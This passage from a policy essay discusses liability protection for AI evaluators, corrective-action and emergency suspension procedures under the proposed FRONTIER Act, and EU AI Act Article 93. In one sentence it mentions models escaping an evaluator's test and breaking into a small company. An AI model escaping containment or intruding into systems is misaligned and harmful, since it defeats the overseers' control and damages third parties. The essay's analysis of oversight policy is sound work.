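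There are good reasons to give evaluators some protection. The developer controls the model and earns the money from it, and few insurers would cover a small non-profit against a billion-dollar loss. Without immunity, careful evaluators might avoid the most dangerous models. But the clause also means that an evaluator loses little money by being wrong. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers instead of having them choose their own verifiers, so that insurers would assess the risk with their own capital at stake. Insurers would have a motive to be thorough, but less of one for the worst disasters, where the losses would exceed anything they could pay.

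The immunity is also narrow. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a model escaped from an evaluator's test and broke into one small company, as Anthropic's models did, that company could probably still sue the evaluator. The developer could sue over a leaked secret, or over a harsh report that it claimed was false.

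A licence needs different liability rules for careless security and for honest mistakes in a report. An evaluator should pay for damage caused by its own careless security, up to the amount of insurance the accrediting body requires. It should not be liable for an honest mistake in a report, since developers would otherwise threaten to sue over every unwelcome report. A safe harbour against claims over the testing itself would not cover either case unless the drafter added it.

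### From a finding to a duty to act

An evaluator can get full access, find a serious danger and publish it without anyone being required to act. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. A licence would protect the right to publish such a disagreement, but it would not settle who was right or oblige the company to change course.

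The FRONTIER Act goes somewhat further. When an evaluator recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The evaluator then has a week to say whether that is enough, and its opinion goes to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the original report. The bill itself prescribes no consequence for an unfavourable opinion. The department must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so the consequence would depend on how strict those rules were.

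The bill has a stronger procedure for emergencies. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Under section 8, the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days, and afterwards for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to ten years. But the Secretary need not issue an order or even reply to the evaluator. Section 8 would be the only lawful way to restrict the model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so no other federal official could do it.

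The European Commission has a similar choice. If an evaluation raises serious concern, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

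If an evaluator's warning automatically suspended the model, a private organisation would have control over a product used by millions of people, and a single faulty test could shut it down. Evaluators might also become more reluctant to report problems because the consequences would be so drastic.

A duty to decide would be safer because it would stop the regulator from avoiding a decision, though the regulator could still make the wrong one. The developer would have to answer each serious finding in writing. The regulator would have a fixed time, such as seven days for an urgent warning and 30 for any other, to decide whether to order a correction. It would publish its reasons, with dangerous details removed.
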